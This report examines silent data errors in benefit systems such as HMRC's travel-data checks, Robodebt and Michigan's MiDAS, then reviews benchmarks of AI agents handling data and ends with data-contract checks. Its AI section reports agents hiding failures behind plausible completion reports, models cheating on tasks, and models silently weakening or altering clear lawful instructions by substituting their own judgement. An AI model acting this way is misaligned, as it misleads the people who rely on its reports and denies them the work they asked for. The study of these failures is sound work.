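The National Audit Office calculated that, on a like-for-like basis, HMRC confirmed 38% of the rollout's matches as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. These percentages include people whom the employment check removed, so the pilot's figure is lower than the 61% that HMRC reported.

HMRC initially explained the fall by saying that phone confirmation had made it easier to prove eligibility, which probably accounts for some of it. The longer window may also have contributed, since it would bring in people with old, incomplete trips who were living and working in Britain. The employment check cleared 22% of matches in the rollout, against 13% in the pilot, which fits this second explanation. But the later check was also simpler and more generous to claimants, so the increase could be due to either change or both.

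The missing employment check was only part of the problem. The check eventually cleared 5,327 of the 14,156 eligible families, or 38%. The share with a UK job was probably higher, because some families had already proved their eligibility in other ways. But the check cannot help people who are self-employed or have no job. Even if HMRC had kept it, thousands of eligible families would probably have lost payments, because the travel data were a poor guide to where people lived.

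It is still unclear how poor the travel data is. The National Audit Office did not assess its quality, and neither department has published how often a return journey is missing.

### Savings, repair and compensation

HMRC estimated that the rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had first assumed for the year. The £60 million works out to about £6,300 for each ineligible claim. Since the benefit for one child is about £1,400 a year, the estimate must cover several years of payments in a typical case, and it depends on how long HMRC assumes the payments would otherwise have continued. The five-year projection was £366 million, but Marks now expects less.

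HMRC began fixing the problem within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. It trained the temporary staff to do a simplified employment check and by mid-November had used it to restore 5,327 payments automatically. It also apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and set up a dedicated phone team. It had resolved 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It could not tell the National Audit Office how long families had gone without payments on average.

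By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. About one eligible family in 280 received compensation. People had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, so the total mainly reflects who applied. HMRC nevertheless cited the low total, along with the low number of complaints, as evidence about claimants' experience.

When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it restored the employment check at the start and added ferry and rail journeys to the data. It excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and claims for children born after the absence. Families now get at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything. HMRC began with 50 enquiries a week, and by late July it had opened almost 4,100 and closed about 650. Nearly half of the closed cases were ineligible, but there are too few of them to judge the restarted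 scheme, given how much the early results of the first rollout changed.

### Robodebt: a correct total and a false debt

Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services created false debts from tax records that were usually correct. It compared the earnings that people on benefits had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. People declared their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held one total for each job, often covering the whole year. If someone did not supply payslips or other details, the department's program divided the total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings.

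A simplified benefit shows what this does. Suppose that it pays A$550 a fortnight, and that claimants lose 50 cents for every dollar they earn above A$150:

benefit = 550 − 0.5 × (earnings − 150), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 550

Someone works from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. They then lose the job, claim the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly declare no earnings.

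| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on the benefit | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Reduction per fortnight | A$0 | 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$550 | A$125 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | 13 × 425 = A$5,525 |

The person owes nothing, but the program calculates a debt of A$5,525. The annual total of A$26,000 is accurate, so checking the tax data would not reveal the error. The error arises when the program divides that total into 26 fortnightly figures that nobody recorded.

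Averaging can also hide part of a real debt. A person on the benefit all year might earn A$600 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and declare none of it. The correct reduction is 13 × A$225, or A$2,925. Averaged earnings are A$300 a fortnight, which gives 26 × A$75, or A$1,950. The program misses A$975 because it applies the A$150 allowance in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 with no earnings. Averaging is therefore reliable only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits often don't have.

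The department had used averaging before, but its officers had usually looked for better evidence first. Under Robodebt, officers no longer did most of that work, and people had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove the debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts.

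The Commission also found that officials had known about the problem from the start. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that ministers considered in 2015 did not mention this advice. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected debts based on averaging alone. The government neither appealed those decisions nor applied them to anyone else. It did not stop the practice until November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful.

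In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement. According to his judgment, the government had raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this and agreed to repay it, along with A$112 million in compensation. After the Commission's findings, the group's lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

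### Michigan: averaging and accusations of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with quarterly wages. In October 2013, it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claims with employers' reports and could make a fraud finding without an official's involvement. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' allegations, including that the system spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter.

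Suppose someone earns US$6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining eight. The system spreads the wages evenly over all 13 weeks, which comes to US$500 a week. The claimant has truthfully reported no earnings for the eight weeks on benefits, so the system flags a discrepancy in each of them.

MiDAS went further than Robodebt by treating the discrepancy as possible fraud. It sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within about ten days, MiDAS could find fraud by default. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

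The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings the system made on its own and withdrew 93% of them. The wages employers reported may well have been right in most of these cases. The fault lay in the rules, under which the system used invented weekly earnings and treated silence as proof of intent. The agency also introduced a data error by treating messages in unused accounts as received by the claimants. In 2022, the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action in state court.

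### Tennessee: lost health coverage

Tennessee's Medicaid eligibility system had faults in both its data and its rules. TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, introduced the system in 2019. The consultancy Deloitte had built it for more than US$400 million. A group of adults and children who had lost coverage sued in 2020. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a federal district court ruled that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

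People can qualify for Medicaid in many ways, and the state must consider all of them before it ends someone's coverage. Someone who no longer qualifies because of low income, for example, may still qualify because of a disability. The court found that the system did not always load the right data or consider every way a person could qualify. Comparing the loaded data with the source can reveal the first fault. The second is in the system's rules, and it can end coverage even for someone whose data is correct.

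TennCare also refused some people a hearing because it decided that they had not raised a valid dispute about the facts. It is hard to raise one without knowing which fact the system got wrong. The judge wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get benefits that the law gives them. Other states made mistakes with automated decisions in 2023, when they rechecked people's Medicaid eligibility after the pandemic.

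### New Zealand: unread forms and a missing exemption

New Zealand's 2026 suspensions are a borderline case of silent data corruption. The backlog of forms was partly a data problem, and staff could have limited the harm by checking the unprocessed forms before suspending anyone, or by pausing all suspensions until they had cleared the backlog. Such checks would not have helped the pensioners who lost their Winter Energy Payment, because that fault was in the law.

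### Which faults officials knew about

HMRC's longer window and its inflated count of eligible families are the clearest examples in these cases of errors that nobody in charge knew about. Checks on the data could have found both within a day.

Officials knew about several of the other problems and carried on. HMRC knew that the travel data included people who never flew, and it relied on later enquiries to identify them. The Australian government had legal advice against averaging for years before it stopped the practice. Michigan's agency chose to let its system decide alone, though it may not have known how often the system was wrong until it reviewed the cases. Tennessee falls in between, because it found and fixed some defects while defending the system in court. More monitoring would have helped little in Australia, because the people who could have stopped the scheme already had the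 evidence.

| Fault | Time undetected or uncorrected | Who noticed | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC: the travel window grew to five years | From August 2025 until an unpublished date during or after the rollout | HMRC, looking back | Earliest departure date in each file |
| HMRC: flight data lacked some return journeys | Known before the pilot; about ten weeks of the rollout before HMRC acted | Claimants, journalists and MPs | Results by region, and other evidence of residence |
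| HMRC: the count of eligible families was too high | About three months | HMRC's statisticians | Case numbers against the list of opened enquiries |
| Robodebt: the program averaged annual earnings | About five years after the first legal advice | Government lawyers, then claimants and tribunal members | Payslips for the fortnights in question |
| Michigan: the system averaged wages and presumed fraud | About two years | Claimants and their lawyers | An official's review of a sample before any penalty |
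| Tennessee: the system used wrong data and skipped routes to coverage | About a year before the lawsuit | People who lost coverage and their lawyers | A test of every route before coverage ends |
| New Zealand: the law had no exemption for pensioners' winter payments | More than three months before senior leaders knew the extent | A member of staff | A trial run of the new rule on pensioners' records |

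## What AI agents get wrong when they handle data

England's missing test results and Australia's false debts came from programs that followed fixed rules and the people who ran them. An AI agent doing this kind of work can also lose records and misread fields. It makes some errors of its own too, such as changing values that nobody asked it to change. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks.

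### Code or rewriting

An agent usually begins by reading part of a file. It can then change the data by writing a short program, often in Python or SQL (the standard language for databases), and running it on the whole file. Or it can rewrite the file directly, with the language model producing the new version piece by piece.

A program applies the same choice to every row it covers. If the agent in the hypothetical benefits agency writes code that strips out decimal points, all 180,000 wages become a hundred times too large. Anyone who looks at ten rows will probably notice the error, and if the agency kept the original file, it can fix every wage by correcting one line of code and rerunning the program. A wrong choice that affects only a few rows, such as those of claimants with two jobs, is harder to find.

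Having a model rewrite data directly is less predictable than having it change the data with code. The model has to reproduce every value, including those that should stay the same, and it can get any of them wrong. So ten correct rows are weak evidence that the next thousand are correct, and if there are errors, there is no line of code to correct.

The agent's method often depends on the size of the file. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 180,000 wage records would probably take up more than a million of them, so an agent more or less has to use code. Rewriting is more likely with shorter material, such as case notes or a list that matches ID numbers to types of leave. An error in a short list can still affect thousands of people if the pipeline uses the list for every record.

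### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much language models damage a document over a long series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional material, including accounts, family trees and crystallography files. Each of its 310 work environments contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten possible edits and some related documents that the model does not need.

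To score an edited document, a researcher normally needs a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided this by choosing edits that a second instruction can undo. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one, in date order. A perfect model ends up with the document it started from, so the researchers could use a simple score:

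score after k edits = similarity(original document, document after k/2 round trips)

The score runs from 0% to 100%. For each kind of material, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the contents and compares them. In a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not.

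The researchers tested 19 models on ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits. A severe failure, in the last column below, is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
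| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three best models lost about 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. A short trial would not have predicted the ranking, because GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

The damage is uneven, which the often-quoted average of 25% of the content lost does not show. The best models returned the document almost intact in most rounds, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. Severe failures caused about 80% of the damage, so someone who checks the first few edits and finds them perfect may stop checking too soon.

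Second, when the stronger models damaged content, they mostly altered it, whereas the weaker ones mostly deleted it. A reconciliation check that counts rows before and after an edit will therefore catch a weak model that drops records but miss most of the damage from a strong one, because the number of rows stays the same.

The damage slowed over time but did not stop. If every round trip had done as much damage as the first, GPT 5.4 would have ended at about 56% (0.943¹⁰) instead of 71.5%. In a longer test of 100 edits, it fell to 58.7%.

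Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Removing irrelevant documents raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

Python files were the main exception. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved them almost perfectly. Across all 52 kinds of material, even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11. Models may do well on code because developers can automatically test whether it works and train on the results. But a model that can preserve a Python program may still make mistakes when writing a new one.

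### Why tools did not help

Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models a basic harness, software that let them use tools to read and write files and run code. The models' final scores were about six points lower on average than without tools. GPT 5.4's score dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%.

One reason is that the models had two to five times as much text to process when they used tools. Another is that they often still wrote out the new file themselves instead of editing it with code. GPT 5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits, and the older GPT 4.1 for only 10%.

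The experiment leaves open whether code is safer than rewriting for routine changes to a table. The researchers wanted edits that require some understanding of the text, so they deliberately left out tasks that a short program can complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Much of the work in a benefits pipeline is closer to those excluded tasks.

The benchmark has other limits. It is harsher than work in a well-run office because nobody checks the document between edits, but its documents are much shorter than many real ones. The method doesn't show which half of a round trip went wrong. It also excludes irreversible edits, which are common in data cleaning. For example, an agent that deletes duplicates cannot restore them unless it kept a separate record.

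*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test. They wrote that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools, and that their harness did not represent such systems. That is a fair point, but they gave no figures for how much the extra checks help.

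### Newer models

Every model that Laban and colleagues tested on DELEGATE-52 is now out of date, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on the models of late 2026. The final score rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, and the tested versions of the two came out only 16 months apart.

Two later benchmarks suggest that the problem persists. *AVCodeEdit* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and two other recent models on 50 audio-video projects, adding one new editing goal in each of three rounds. By the third round, the models still passed only 88% to 92% of the source-material checks they had passed at the start. *DocOps* (2026) tested agents on office-style documents in their native formats. Performance fell substantially when tasks had many dependent steps or required the agent to preserve the document's structure.

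Neither benchmark uses accounts or wage files, and their scores cannot be compared with DELEGATE-52 scores. The results are reason enough to keep checking the output of newer models, but they cannot show how much the models have improved.

### Wrong joins and tidied values

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write the code for a whole pipeline. The agent extracts the data, loads it into a database and then transforms it there, an order known as ELT. The original benchmark, ELT-Bench, has 100 tasks that together require 203 finished tables.

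When ELT-Bench first appeared, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.5 loaded the data correctly in 37% of the tasks and got 1% of the finished tables right. When Zanoli and colleagues switched the model to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the same agent software, the agent loaded the data correctly in 96% of the tasks and got 23% of the tables right.

In 81 tasks, the agent produced tables with at least one column that differed from the expected answer, for a total of 660 mismatched columns. Claude Opus 4.5 traced the cause of each mismatch, and a data engineer reviewed every diagnosis.

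| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share of all mismatches | Share of the agent's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty SQL logic | 221 | 33.5% | 50.0% |
| Wrong type of join | 157 | 23.8% | 35.5% |
| Wrong source table or column | 38 | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Other errors by the agent | 26 | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| Faults in the benchmark | 218 | 33.0% | – |

The first two causes account for 86% of the errors the agent itself made. The paper's discussion gives their share of the agent's failures as 57.3%, but that figure is their share of all mismatches. The agent rarely misunderstood the subject (16 columns). It usually knew what to calculate but wrote SQL that calculated something slightly different.

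Joins are a good example. The hypothetical agency has 200,000 claims and 180,000 wage records. An inner join keeps only the claims that have a match, so it returns 180,000 rows and drops the 20,000 claimants without an employer. A left join, which differs by one word in the command, keeps all 200,000 claims and leaves the wage blank where there is none.

A common fault in the SQL logic was mishandling ties. When asked for the film with the highest replacement cost, the agent sorted the films and took the first one, even when several shared the highest cost. In a benefits pipeline, the same error could do harm if a claimant has two jobs that started on the same day. An agent selecting the latest job would pick one arbitrarily and leave out the wage from the other.

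The agent also trimmed spaces, changed capital letters and reformatted entries in values that it should have copied exactly. Errors with spaces alone affected 12 columns in eight databases. Such changes can break a later join if the other table still has the original values. The agent made the opposite mistake when it assumed that the data were already tidy. In one case, it searched for "USA" in a column that used "United States".

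The agent usually got most of each table right, so someone who skims one will mostly see correct values. On the corrected benchmark, it matched 84% of the assessable columns but only a third of the tables in full.

### Faults in the benchmark

A third of the mismatches were not the agent's fault. In one task, the agent gave a country's growth rate as 0.0441 while the expected answer was 4.41, the same rate as a percentage, and the scoring program marked the answers for all 178 countries wrong. In another, the expected answer for "the most influential user" of a website came from an unexplained rule that selected two users with a reputation score of exactly 995, although more than 300 users ranked higher.

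Zanoli and colleagues changed the scoring program to accept equivalent formats and removed 30 columns whose expected answers made no sense. The number of correct tables rose from 46 to 66 (33% of the total) without any change to the agent. A second type of agent got a different set of 66 right. The original benchmark had therefore made agents look worse than they were, partly because it used an older model and partly because of its errors.

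For someone who runs a pipeline, though, the corrected scores may be a little too generous. The new scoring program accepts 0.0441 in place of 4.41, which is sensible in a test of reasoning, but a program that takes percentages as input would treat 0.0441 as growth of 0.04%. The corrected benchmark also accepts some answers in which the agent replaced a blank with a zero, if the instructions did not cover blanks. In the benefits agency, a blank means the wage is unknown, while a zero means the person earned nothing, and the payment rule treats them very differently.

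The findings also come from a single model released in 2025, and one engineer assigned most of the causes. Three other people classified a sample of 50 columns and agreed closely on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The general pattern is therefore fairly reliable for that model, but a newer model may make fewer errors of each kind, or different errors.

### Problems that nobody mentioned

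ELT-Bench specifies which tables the agent should use and what the result should contain. In real work, the agent may also have to notice problems in the data. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman) distinguishes the ability to find a hazard from the ability to handle one that somebody has pointed out.

They give the example of a file that lists the companies in the S&P 500 share index. Each row has a date followed by all the company codes in one field, separated by commas. An agent that expects one code per field might read only the first and produce a normal-looking table that tracks one company instead of the whole index.

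The benchmark DiscRun-Bench has 33 task versions in ten groups, based on real data including river flows, business loans and Chicago food inspections. Each group has a plain version that mentions no hazard, and most of the other versions name one. The scoring program checks separately whether the data are right and whether the agent reported the hazard.

Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 57% of the hazards that nobody had mentioned and 76% of those that the instructions named. On the versions with a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 70%, Haiku 57%, GPT-4o-mini 9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite none. Many of the weaker models' failures were easy to spot because their answers lacked required fields or had the wrong format.

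Sonnet and Haiku reported some types of hazard far more reliably than others. Between them, they reported the need for a unit conversion in 37 of 38 attempts, but reported a mismatch between a file's format and its supplied documentation in only 1 of 37. They seem to have relied too much on the documentation. That is worrying for public agencies, which often depend on a supplier's description of a file.

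Chen and Arifuzzaman then tested whether Haiku was unable to notice the hazards or had not been prompted to report them. They made it write a short plan before it started, listing its goals, the likely input files and the expected outputs. After it finished, a checking step reviewed the answer and could send it back. Across all the versions tested, the share of hazards that Haiku reported rose from 74% to 90%. The larger Sonnet model reported 85% without the extra steps. Haiku's average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90.

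The researchers conclude that silent failure depends largely on what the agent's instructions ask it to report. The evidence supports this for Haiku, but with some caveats. Nearly half of the rise in the task score came from software that accepted badly wrapped answers, which is unrelated to noticing hazards. The same steps did not help GPT-4o-mini or Flash-Lite. The benchmark also checks for keywords about real hazards without counting needless warnings, so an agent that warned about everything would score well, even though a caseworker who receives 50 warnings a day may stop reading them.

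### Whether the agent admits a problem

An agent can notice a problem and still leave it out of its report. In a benchmark called RADAR, for example, there were 405 silent errors among 580 failed runs. Some agents even turn error messages into plausible reports. Suppose the June wage file is missing and an agent uses March's instead. If the agent reports only that it has finished, staff may not know to look for the right file, and the agency may suspend thousands of payments because of out-of-date wages.

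Developers' broad safety figures are of limited help here. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks in Codex, its coding agent. This figure does not measure how often the model fails to mention a missing file.

Chen and Arifuzzaman note that another developer, Anthropic, made a related claim when it released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, highlighting the model's improved ability to flag uncertain items for a person to review. This is Anthropic's description of its own product, and an agency cannot infer from it how often the model will flag a missing wage file.

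Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, described a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. It is reasonable to infer larger problems when a model cheats often. A low rate is less informative, because a model that rarely cheats in a test may still change an instruction it disagrees with or fail to mention a missing file.

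*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested the last of these. It gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business instructions, such as drafting agreed payment terms, and counted how often each model weakened or changed an instruction without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7% and GPT-6.2 Sol in 12.4%. The 13 non-Claude models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the changes, the Claude model admitted in about three-quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement.

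These were drafting tasks, so the percentages should not be read as error rates for wage files. But the results show how much a model's ranking depends on the test. Anthropic's newest models did well in the report on cheating that Cawley described, yet Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest rates of silent changes in AlShikh's test. The closest equivalent for data work would be to tell an agent to copy every amount exactly, then check whether it did.

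### Which faults better models can fix

Loading errors have declined fastest. Moving from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 nearly eliminated them in ELT-Bench, at least for the source types it covers. Damage from rewriting also fell quickly between model generations. An agency that chooses a small or older model because its pipeline runs every night may still have both problems.

Reliance on out-of-date information also falls as models improve, but less evenly. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested what happens when one agent passes its notes to another and some are stale. Stronger models relied on stale notes less in all four types of task, but inheriting them did the most harm to models of middling ability. The strongest models handled stale notes by comparing them with current ones. When there was nothing current to compare with, stale notes harmed every model. An agent that finds only March's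 wage file also has nothing current to compare it with, so a better model will not help much unless something else shows that the file should be June's.

Progress on unrequested changes is less steady. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured how far models went beyond the smallest edit that would fix a piece of code. Claude Opus 4.7 made more excess changes than the older Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.5 made fewer than GPT-5.4. A more explicit instruction cut the excess by between 18% and 50% for all 13 reasoning models in the main comparison, and most of them also got a larger share of fixes right. Telling an agent to change nothing else is therefore easy and worthwhile, but at least half of the excess changes remained in these tests.

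Some mistakes come from ambiguous requests. In one ELT-Bench task, the agent had to find how many matches each football team had won in "the 2010 season". It used the season that ended in 2010, but the expected answer was for the season that began that year, and only about 40% of the figures agreed. People have the same difficulty. When three data engineers independently wrote queries for the 30 columns that the researchers later removed, pairs of them agreed on an average of only 58% of the columns.

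A benefits agency can easily write an ambiguous request. "Earnings in March" might mean pay for work done in March or pay received in March, and choosing the wrong one could stop someone's benefit. A more capable model may detect the ambiguity, but it cannot determine which meaning the law requires or the agency intends.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it continues with work that does not depend on the reply and waits for an answer on consequential decisions. That works when someone is available to answer. For a pipeline that runs at 2 a.m., the agency has to define "earnings in March" in advance or tell the agent to leave the affected claims alone until staff arrive.

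## Checking data when they arrive

A pipeline that runs unattended can reject a bad file only if someone has already defined what a good file is. That definition belongs in the data contract, which lists the supplier's promises in a form a program can check. The pipeline should compare each new file with its contract before any later step uses the data.

### Writing the contract

Bitol's *Open Data Contract Standard (ODCS)* (2025) is a free template for these contracts. Its sections include the schema, data quality, service levels, support contacts and the people responsible. According to *ODCS v3.2 and ODPS v1.1*, the project also approved a section in May 2026 that gives AI systems context about the data.

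A contract that lists only fields and types adds little to the schema. It should also cover the period, the expected volume, the meaning of each field, who must announce a change and what happens if the supplier breaks a promise. For the wage file in the hypothetical benefits agency, assume that a clearing service collects the employers' figures and sends them on. A short contract could look like this:

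| Term | Wage file for June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rows | One per claimant, with pay from all jobs added together |
| Identity number | Nine characters of text, never blank and never repeated |
| Pay | Pounds and pence, from 0.00 to 20,000.00; blank if unknown |
| Latest pay date | From 1 to 30 June 2026 |
| Meaning of "pay" | Money the person received in June, before tax; never a running total |
| Volume | 175,000 to 185,000 rows |
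| Delivery | By 6 a.m. on 3 July, with a separate message giving the number of rows, the total pay and the file's hash |
| Changes | The service's data manager writes to the agency's data manager at least 30 days ahead |
| Breach | The agency holds the file, suspends no payments because of it and phones the service the same day |

A program can check most of these lines but not the meaning of "pay" or whether the service announced a change. Those lines are still useful because a programmer at the clearing service can read them before changing the field.

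Receivers should base the limits on what their own processes can handle rather than on the data-sharing agreement, which in HMRC's case allowed the five-year window.

*Formalizing ETLT and ELTL Design Patterns and Proposing Enhanced Variants* (2025) argues that contracts should be mandatory and impossible to bypass. In its example from sustainability reporting, a negative figure for energy consumption reached financial dashboards and delayed regulatory filings by weeks. A one-line rule that consumption cannot be negative would have blocked the figure. The paper also recommends keeping contracts in a central catalogue. If the catalogue records every version, staff can look up which terms applied to an old file.

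### Seven checks and their blind spots

| Check | Example of a fault it catches | Example of a fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rows and total pay against the sender's figures | The file loses 9,000 rows on the way | Two people's wages change places |
| File hash | Any change after the sender computed the hash | Any fault already in the file |
| Schema | The pay column disappears or contains text | The pay column contains running totals |
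| Values at a software limit | The file stops at exactly 65,536 rows | The file stops at a limit that nobody listed |
| Freshness | March's file arrives in June | June's file includes some wages copied from March |
| Range | £900 becomes £90,000 | £150 becomes £15,000 |
| Comparison of distributions | A fifth of the wages become running totals | A few hundred wages become running totals |

Reconciliation with the sender is the most valuable of these checks for lost records, because the sender's count and the received count should match exactly. If the average wage is £1,200, the service should report 180,000 rows and £216 million. If the file loses its last 9,000 rows, it will contain 171,000 rows and about £205 million. Reconciliation would catch the loss of even one row. The contract's volume range would also catch the loss of 9,000 rows, but it would miss a loss of 3,000.

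The service needs to take its figures from its own database. If it instead counts the rows in a file that its export program has already cut short, both counts will be wrong by the same amount.

General-purpose systems often set looser limits on row counts. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that build and monitor pipelines and first warn when a step loses 30% of its rows. That threshold may suit steps that filter data, but it would miss the 5% loss in the wage file. The system's contracts can also require a step to return as many rows as it received, and an agency would need that rule here.

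A file hash works like the checksums that protect data on disks, but covers the whole file. If the hash on arrival matches the one the sender supplied, the file almost certainly did not change on the way. Opening and resaving a file in a spreadsheet program usually changes the hash even if every value stays the same, so the agency should compute the hash before anyone opens the file.

Schema checks should run before the pipeline saves anything to a shared database. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) recommends this order so that an error found late doesn't leave half-finished results in storage. The checks should cover the data as well as the column headings, since a column named "pay" may not contain pay figures.

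A schema check can also miss a change in what each row represents. If the clearing service starts sending one row per job, a claimant with two jobs will have two rows, and a later join may count that person twice. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) warns that schema checks, type checks and tests on samples all miss such errors, which inflate totals. But in the wage file, the rule against repeated identity numbers would catch the duplicates, as long as the program checks every row.

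To check whether data have hit a software limit, the agency needs a list of limits, such as the row limits of the old and new Excel formats (65,536 and 1,048,576) and the largest whole number that many database fields can hold (2,147,483,647). The check should also flag a count one below the row limit, because the column headings take up a row. Several long text entries that all stop at the same length, such as 255 characters, are also a warning sign. These checks are particularly useful when the sender provides no count.

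For freshness, the program should look at dates inside the data, because copying an old file can give it today's date.

### A time window that grows from one year to five

A contract can include the date check that HMRC lacked. Suppose the agency also receives a monthly list of claimants who seem to have gone abroad in the past 12 months, and expects it to contain between 3,800 and 4,600 names. In August 2026 the sender starts looking back five years, which adds names, and matching names more strictly, which removes almost as many.

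| | July's file | August's file |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 4,200 | 4,250 |
| Volume check: 3,800 to 4,600 rows | Pass | Pass |
| Earliest departure | 3 July 2025 | 9 August 2021 |
| Date check: no departure more than 12 months before the file | Pass | Fail |

The program should also report how many rows fall outside the range. One departure in 1921 is probably a typing error, while 3,000 departures before 2025 suggest that the data came from a different search.

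A shortened window needs a separate check. If the sender cut the window from a year to three months, every departure would still be less than a year old. To catch that, the contract could require the earliest departure to fall in the first month of the one-year window, which is reasonable for a file with thousands of rows.

### Comparing distributions

The distribution of a column is the share of its values in each category or band. A simple way to compare two distributions is the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in any one share:

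L∞ = the largest value of |new share − old share|

Suppose the payroll software that reports a fifth of the wages switches from monthly pay to running totals at the start of the tax year. April's file is still correct because the total so far equals the month's pay, but in May the wages reported by that software double.

| Monthly pay | April | May | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £500 | 20% | 17% | −3 points |
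| £500 to £999 | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| £1,000 to £1,499 | 30% | 28% | −2 points |
| £1,500 or more | 10% | 20% | +10 points |

The largest change is 10 percentage points, so the distance is 0.10. If normal months differ by no more than 0.03, a limit of 0.05 would catch the fault, even though nearly every wage in the file is believable.

If the software handled only 1% of the wages, the fault could move no share by more than one point, and the file would pass even though 1,800 people had wrong wages. The agency can find smaller faults by making the comparison separately for each payroll provider. In this example, the share of the faulty software's wages in the top band rises from 10% to 60%, a distance of 0.50.

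The right limit depends on the column. Sample code for Google's checking tool, reproduced by Tu and colleagues, allows a distance of 0.01 for payment types and 0.001 for company names. Other measures also account for how far values move. The earth mover's distance, for example, treats a shift from £900 to £90,000 as larger than one from £900 to £1,800, while L-infinity would treat them the same if £1,800 and £90,000 both fell in the top band.

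Checks also need a suitable baseline. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes false alarms that arise because weekends differ from weekdays. Its method compares each day's data with summaries of several earlier days, so Monday's data are not judged only against Sunday's. An agency could compare December's wages, which may include bonuses, with those of earlier Decembers. It should also keep rejected files out of the baseline, or the next file with the same fault may look normal.

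### Gene names that became dates

Gene names that spreadsheets turn into dates are among the best-measured examples of altered values. Excel can change SEPT2 to 2-Sep and MARCH1 to 1-Mar without warning when someone opens a list of genes. Researchers described the problem in 2004.

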